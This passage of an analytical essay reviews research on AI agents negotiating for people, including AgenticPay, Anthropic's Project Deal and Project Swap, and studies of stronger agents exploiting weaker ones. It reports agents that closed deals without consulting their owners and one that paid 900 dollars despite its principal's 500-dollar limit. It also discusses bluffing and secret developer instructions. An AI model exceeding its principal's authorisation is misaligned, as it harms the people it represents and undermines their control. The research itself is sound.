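Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, took this approach with a benchmark called AgenticPay. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. The agents negotiate a price along with terms such as the length of a lease or the return policy. Each agent knows how much it cares about each term, but not how much the other side does.

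Suppose each extra month of a lease is worth 50 dollars to the landlord and costs the tenant 20 dollars in lost flexibility. Each extra month adds 30 dollars to the surplus, and a lower rent can compensate the tenant for the lost flexibility. The efficient lease is therefore the longest one allowed. If the agents compromise on a medium length, both could have done better with a longer lease at a lower rent.

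The price cancels out when we add the two sides' gains, so the maximum surplus Z comes from choosing the option with the highest combined value for each term. Liu and colleagues divide each side's gain by Z to get r_b for the buyer and r_s for the seller. They then apply two tests:

- A deal is close to the efficient frontier if r_b + r_s is at least 0.95.
- It is both efficient and even if r_b × r_s is also at least 0.20.

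The second test is lenient. If the agents realise the whole surplus, a split of 72 to 28 still passes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the efficient frontier in 21.2 percent of its agreements, the highest rate of the five models. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5 percent. Only 8.5 percent of Claude's agreements and 8.1 percent of GPT-5.4's were both close to the frontier and divided evenly enough to pass the lenient test, and no model exceeded 8.9 percent. More than half of Claude's near-frontier agreements were therefore too lopsided to pass even that test. Average surplus realised per agreement ranged from 57 percent of the possible total for InternVL3-38B, an open-weight model, to 67 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

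At most 8.2 percent of any model's negotiations ran out of time, so failure to agree wasn't the main problem. InternVL3-38B's average falls from 57 to 29 percent if negotiations that fail and deals that hurt one side count as zero. Timeouts are too rare to explain a drop that large, so many of its agreements probably left one party worse off than no deal.

The benchmark's overall score combines efficiency and evenness, which makes it hard to see whether a low score comes from wasted surplus or an uneven split. Apart from bonuses for reaching a deal and for speed, it depends on 4 × r_b × r_s. A deal that realises the whole surplus but splits it 90 to 10 gets 0.36 on this measure, and so does an even deal that gives each side 0.3 and wastes 40 percent of the surplus. A division rule might fix the first deal by changing only the price, but the agents in the second need to find better terms.

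Liang and Xu's agents had only one hidden fact to deal with. AgenticPay's agents had a harder job, because they had to work out how much the other side valued each term while under instructions to keep their own preferences confidential. Some tasks also involved several buyers or sellers. In those tasks, Z is the surplus of the best possible pair, so a buyer who chose the second-best seller couldn't reach the frontier even with perfect terms. The choice of partner explains only part of the shortfall, though. With failed deals counted as zero, Gemini averaged 52 percent in these larger markets and still only 58 percent when there was one buyer and one seller.

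Language models can do better in other settings. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) compared negotiated contracts with every contract the agents could have written. When chance played no role, several pairs of models agreed on contracts on or near the frontier.

### Similar totals from different conduct

Agents that reach similar totals may still bargain in very different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and 1 dollar for the other colours. Each player proposed three trades, such as four blue chips for five green ones, and the other two could accept or refuse.

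The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then repeated the games with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the others might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. When others accept or refuse a trade, it rules out the values that don't fit their choices.

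To find the maximum surplus, Qian and colleagues calculated which division of the chips had the highest total value without making anyone worse off. This calculation uses everyone's private values, so the players had no sure way of reaching it. The table shows the average percentage that each kind of group achieved:

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
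| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well, but they proposed different trades. In the three-colour game, an accepted trade earned the proposer an average of $1.21 among people, $0.44 with GPT-4o and $3.17 with the Bayesian agents. People usually exchanged about one chip for one. GPT-4o gave away nearly 1.8 chips for each one it received, and the other players usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more and were often refused, but they still earned the most in total.

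GPT-4o lost little by being generous here because every group contained only one kind of player. A copy that gave away chips on its turn could benefit from another copy's generosity on the next. In a group with two Bayesian agents, it might have lost out repeatedly. The experiment didn't include mixed groups, so the similar totals don't show that a person could safely let GPT-4o bargain for them.

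Trading one chip for one also doesn't guarantee an even deal. Suppose a blue chip is worth 45 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of them. If the owner trades the blue chip for the other player's green chip, the owner gains 5 cents and the other player gains 40. Total surplus doesn't measure this imbalance either, because it adds up the gains regardless of who gets them.

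Both people and language models missed profitable trades. GPT-4o often gave up chips early and then couldn't accept a better offer that required them. Asking the models to generate three proposals and choose the best didn't substantially improve their results.

### Whether principals would keep choosing cooperative agents

Principals may stop choosing an agent that does well against its own copies once they can choose a tougher one. Suppose two companies can each send a flexible agent or a tough one. Two flexible agents earn 6 each. If a tough agent meets a flexible one, the tough agent earns 8 while the flexible one earns 3. Two tough agents earn nothing.

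The flexible pair has the highest total, but either company could gain 2 by switching to a tough agent, a possible gain called regret. In the equilibrium where both companies choose at random, each sends the tough agent 40 percent of the time. Neither has any regret, but each earns 4.8 on average instead of 6, and 16 percent of deals fail.

In a meta-game, each strategy is a whole agent instead of an individual offer. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues used this approach in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025) to study how agents divide items they value differently. They compared nine language-model variants with agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that followed simple fixed strategies. They estimated the meta-game's payoffs from the negotiation results and found its equilibria. They then measured regret, total welfare and whether either side envied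 the other's items. They repeated the calculations on resampled data to see how much the results might depend on chance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Prompts with more strategic guidance reduced obvious mistakes.

GPT-4o was hard to exploit here but gave away many chips in the trading game. These results don't contradict each other, because the two games have different rules and opponents. But labeling a model generous or tough based on one game would be risky, and both studies ranked models that are now old.

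### Newer models and other measures

In more recent benchmarks, agents also rarely fail to agree. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had models run a simulated business for a year. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. This count excludes the 10.9 percent of negotiations that the models started and never returned to.

In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached a deal in 98.2 percent of negotiations and got about 67 percent of the surplus in those deals. The benchmark calls this share "surplus efficiency", but the agents bargained only over price, so the rest went to the other side and was not lost. A higher score means a larger share for the tested agent, and a perfect score would leave its counterpart with nothing.

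Agents that bargain harder may get a larger share of the surplus but reach fewer deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller. It got 72.6 percent of the surplus when it made a deal, but it had the lowest agreement rate among sellers, at 91.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among buyers and got only 24.3 percent of the surplus. However, OpenAI's o3 got a large share and still reached agreement often, because it opened with ambitious demands and then conceded enough to close the deal.

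More capable models don't necessarily reach more even deals. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that across more than 30 models and 5,000 games, more capable agents increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker ones. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help them bargain.

Researchers have tested newer models than those in the four main studies. *TERMS-Bench* includes GPT-5.5, and the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues described earlier included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol's barter results suggest that newer models can find good trades in small problems, but AgenticPay's contracts are a harder test.

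### How to test a built-in rule

An experiment can show that a division rule helps only if it separates the rule's effect from the effects of anything added with it. Hua and colleagues' Shapley-Coop method, for example, added planning steps and a message format along with a rule, and *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) guides agents through a whole workflow for dividing items. Smithline and colleagues found that strategic advice can help by itself, so a fair comparison should give some agents advice without a rule.

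The same models could negotiate the same contracts under five conditions:

- The agents bargain freely.
- They also receive advice on finding terms that benefit both sides.
- They receive the same advice and an instruction to aim for Nash's solution.
- They receive the same advice, but with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead of Nash's.
- A mediator asks both agents for their values and proposes Nash's solution, which either can refuse.

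If agents did better with Nash's rule than with advice alone, the improvement would come from the rule. If they did equally well with Kalai–Smorodinsky, having a shared rule would matter more than which rule they shared. The mediator's results would show how much the benefit shrinks when agents can lie about their values, especially if compared with the results of a mediator that had the true values.

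The contracts should have several terms, because a rule can't add much when agents already agree on a price 98 or 99 percent of the time. In the two-good problem discussed earlier, Albayaydh and Zhao expect agents to settle for the wasteful equal split of each good unless a protocol guides them. They also propose a task in which three agents divide five jobs with private costs, which would test whether a rule works for more than two parties. In every task, the researchers should report agreement, total gains, delay and each party's share separately, and count deals that hurt any party as failures.

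The experiment should also include pairs in which only one agent follows the rule. If that agent does at least as well as it would by bargaining freely, a developer could adopt the rule without waiting for others. If the agent does worse, developers would need to agree on the rule in advance, even if the rule increases the total gain when both agents follow it.

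## What happens when one side has the stronger agent?

Nash's rule gives each side 6 dollars in the 12-dollar sale because it assumes two equally skilled bargainers. Economists can drop this assumption by giving the seller a strength α between 0 and 1, giving the buyer 1 − α, and maximising

(a − a₀)^α × (b − b₀)^(1 − α).

When the parties can pay each other, the seller gets a fraction α of the surplus. With α = 0.6, the seller gains $7.20 and the price rises from $8 to $9.20. The formula describes the effect of strength but doesn't justify giving a principal more for having a cleverer agent. The CoCo value rewards a strong position rather than a clever agent. It assumes that both sides would play perfectly, so a principal in a strong position can still lose money by sending a weak agent.

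### A market run by Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a better agent gains more when the goods are real. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Each person had a budget of 100 dollars, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic wrote each agent's instructions from these answers.

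The market ran in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, where the agents took turns in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language. They never consulted the people they represented, which Anthropic doesn't recommend outside an experiment.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned which market was real only after they completed a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

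The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
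| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Each of the two price effects is about an eighth of the average price, which was $20.05. The effects add together, so if a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer swapped models, the expected price of the same item would rise by $5.13.

Some of the gap came from the agents' opening prices. Opus asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to 65. Haiku asked 40 dollars for the same ruby and sold it for 35. A broken folding bike sold for 65 dollars when Opus was the selling agent and 38 when Haiku was, with the same human buyer and seller both times.

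Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades, because the completed deals weren't a random sample. But the result was similar for the 44 items that were sold in both mixed markets, by Opus in one and a different model in the other, with Opus getting $3.64 more on average.

It's less clear that better agents increased the total gain. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Additional deals could increase the total, and two more is a large increase when people averaged about 5.7 deals per market. But if Opus created many new deals, the real market, where everyone had Opus, should have had more deals than the other three. It had 186, while the others averaged 199. Opus agents in the mixed markets may instead have reached attractive goods before Haiku agents did.

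### Whether people noticed

Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen ranked their results with Opus higher, and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher. People also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

Anthropic concludes that the people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. This is probably right, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Participants may also have cared more about which goods they got than about a couple of dollars.

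The fairness ratings are easier to explain, because someone who sees only their own deal has little to compare it with. If a seller in the 12-dollar sale gets 5 dollars instead of 8, the seller still gains 3 dollars and never learns that the buyer would have paid 14. The participants in this experiment did see the results of all four markets, which no ordinary customer would.

### Instructions and knowledge of the principal

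Some participants asked for a tough negotiator, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", but these instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for toughness got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap. Buyers who asked for it paid no less than other buyers. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck because its owner had requested it.

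Other evidence suggests that instructions can matter. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an MIT competition, modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents with different strategies played each other in about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, "warmer" agents got better outcomes. Competitors presumably put more thought into their strategies than Anthropic's employees did in a ten-minute interview, and few people who want a tough bargainer would think to ask for a warm one.

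Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books on an open trading floor, haggled and agreed on swaps. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Anthropic tested how well the agents knew their principals by having each person rank ten books and comparing that ranking with the agent's. The agent put 61 percent of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order as its person did. That is about 27 pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 that guessing would get right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

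Agents that are right about their person's preferences 61 percent of the time can still make many bad swaps. Suppose two such agents agree to exchange books because each thinks its person would prefer the other book. If their errors are independent, both people get a book they like better in only 37 percent of swaps. Both are worse off in 15 percent, and in the remaining 48 percent one person gains while the other loses. Anthropic likewise found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the participants.

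The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But a stronger negotiator is of limited use to someone whose tastes it has misunderstood, and may only be better at winning a book that person doesn't want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard the owner already had.

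### Other contests between unequal agents

A 2025 study by Zhu, Pei and colleagues also found that stronger agents exploit weaker ones. In its account of the research, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Stanford University's AI institute (HAI) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable. Sellers with weaker agents lost money too.

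Two percent of the price can be a large part of the surplus. Suppose a supplier sells 100 million dollars of goods a year at a profit of 4 million. If a retailer's stronger agent gets the price down by 2 percent, the supplier loses half its profit. For a person buying one phone, a price 2 percent higher might cost an extra 20 dollars.

A weak agent can also accept a deal that is worse than no deal. In one of the study's examples, a buyer hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone that normally costs 1,000, and the agent agreed to pay 900. A bargaining formula with a low α wouldn't predict this, because the formula never leaves a party below its disagreement point. The harm came from the agent ignoring its principal's limit as well as from weak haggling.

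Very weak agents also cost the other side money. The blog post *LLMs better sellers than buyers* summarises a benchmark of more than 110 negotiation tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 closed every deal, while the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B let nearly half of its negotiations run out of time. A capable agent facing such a counterpart has a selfish reason to help it reach a deal.

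*PieArena* (2026) compares agents with trained people and finds that the leading agents negotiate about as well as MBA students, so a person who haggles without an agent may increasingly be the weaker side. Its researchers screened 326 chat models to get a varied pool, then collected more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 sessions with people at an elite business school. They also argue that contests between models remain informative for longer than fixed exams, because models can't all reach the maximum score. This is less welcome for principals, because some agents will still lose to others even when all of them are good by today's standards.

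In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, examining which agent does better when two bargain, and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement didn't name the models or the winner, so it adds little so far to the evidence from Anthropic and Stanford on how much having a stronger agent helps.

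Who gets the stronger agents will depend partly on who gains the most from them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe choosing an agent as a trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the effort it saves. If a better agent earns about $2.50 more per sale, someone who sells six things a year gains $15 and may reasonably settle for a cheap agent, while a dealer with 6,000 similar sales gains $15,000. Even if everyone could buy the same agents at the same price, the people who trade most would tend to have the strongest ones.

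### What an agent owes its principal and the other side

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. The company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case without overpowering the other party. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, which relied on two people with knowledge of the talks. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of two agents haggling over a second-hand bike without checking with their owners.

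Legal practice supports loyalty more than equal shares. A lawyer who negotiates a very good deal against a less able opponent has done nothing wrong. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but they don't normally treat a claim about the lowest settlement a client would accept as such a statement. By this standard, the bike seller's agent couldn't lie about the brakes but could bluff about its minimum price.

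There are good reasons to hold AI agents to a similar duty of loyalty. The principal pays for the agent, bears the loss if it concedes too much, and usually can't check how hard it tried. If a developer secretly told its agents to concede more to weak opponents, principals would be paying for generosity they hadn't agreed to. The agent also can't be sure who needs the money, since a rich company may not have bothered to buy a strong agent, while a person may have saved up for one.

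But the comparison with lawyers fails when one developer's agents work for both sides. Lawyers generally can't represent two clients against each other unless both give informed consent. In Project Deal, Claude represented everyone. If Anthropic made all its agents tougher, it would help each customer at another's expense. A small advantage built into a widely used model can also move money in the same direction across millions of deals, while a lawyer's skill affects only that lawyer's cases.

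Restraint can even be in the principals' own interest. Consider the sealed-offer game again, with the same uniform limits as before, but suppose that some agents honestly name their principals' true limits while others exaggerate strategically. Against an honest seller, a strategic buyer does best by bidding two thirds of its value. The table shows average gains as percentages of the possible total:

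| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest | Strategic | 22 | 67 | 89 |
| Strategic | Strategic | 42 | 42 | 84 |

If people buy about as often as they sell, they all do better when both sides use honest agents than when both use strategic ones. A developer that served the whole market could therefore defend restraint as the policy its customers would choose out of self-interest before they knew which side they would be on.

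As the second row shows, a rival developer that sells strategic agents can offer its customers 67 instead of 50. Most of that gain comes from people whose agents stayed honest, which gives them a strong reason to switch. Restraint is therefore hard to sustain unless agents can recognise each other's policies or a marketplace enforces the same policy on everyone. The argument for restraint is also weaker for principals who always buy, always sell, or know they will have the stronger agent.

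The two positions conflict less than they seem to. When the contract has several terms, a stronger agent can help both sides by finding a better delivery date or a more suitable product, and nobody objects to that. Even when price is the only issue, exploiting a counterpart's obvious malfunction is different from bargaining well. Suppose the seller's agent in the iPhone example knew that the buyer had set a firm limit of 500 dollars. By accepting 900, it would profit from an agreement that the buyer never authorised. If the agent had to stop and ask for confirmation in such cases, the seller would lose little that they had a good claim to.

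The hard cases arise when the other agent is working as intended but is worse at bargaining. In these cases, loyalty to the principal seems the better rule for a single agent, because if it refrains from using its advantage, it mostly transfers its principal's money to someone else. The case for restraint is stronger as an argument for what marketplaces should require of all agents.

### Remedies and what they cost

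A marketplace could give everyone the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. That would remove the gap between Opus and Haiku, but either someone must pay for the better model or everyone must use the cheaper one. Principals would lose the freedom to choose an agent they trust, and a flaw that lets outsiders manipulate the model would affect every participant.

Results can also be unequal when both sides use the same model. In Liang and Xu's experiments, two copies sometimes split the surplus very unevenly. A model will also serve someone better if it knows more about them, so a person who spends an hour explaining their tastes will probably get a better book than one who spends five minutes.

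A fixed split would limit the value of haggling skill more directly. Anthropic's interviews had already asked people for their price limits, so the company could have set every price halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, leaving agents nothing to haggle over. But sellers would then have had a reason to overstate their minimums in the interviews, and buyers to understate their maximums. The sellers who wanted aggressive agents had already named higher asking prices without that incentive. If a strong agent advises its principal on what to report, the result is the one in the second row of the table, where the more honest party loses most.

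If people don't notice that a weaker model represents them, a marketplace could tell them which models both sides are using. They could then switch agents, ask for a fixed price or go elsewhere. But the same information would be available to the stronger agent, which might open with a higher demand as a result.

Disclosure could also start an expensive race to upgrade. Suppose a better agent costs $1 more per deal and shifts the price by $2.50 in its principal's favour. Each side then gains $1.50 by upgrading, whether or not the other does. But if both upgrade, the price stays the same and each has spent an extra dollar, much as Alice and Bob wasted money on their destruction buttons. Both sides come out ahead only if the better agents also find better deals.

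Disclosing prices might help more. A seller who learned that similar bikes usually sell for 65 dollars would have a reason to question an offer of 38, whichever model was negotiating. Disclosure works well for phones but badly for unusual goods such as a lab-grown ruby. Requiring the principal's approval before a deal becomes binding would address a different problem. It would have saved the phone buyer from paying 400 dollars too much, but it takes up some of the time people wanted to save by using an agent.

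None of these measures helps if a business refuses to deal with the agent properly. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) points out that a car dealer can control which prices it discloses, through which channels, and on what conditions, so a buyer may remain at a disadvantage even with a very capable agent. The piece is based on an interview with the head of CarEdge, which has a commercial interest in the question because it sells AI negotiation tools to car buyers. The concern is still reasonable, because an agent can't use competing offers it never sees. Requiring dealers to give agents the same information as human customers would address it. But dealers would then have to answer far more enquiries, many from agents with no serious intention to buy, and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.
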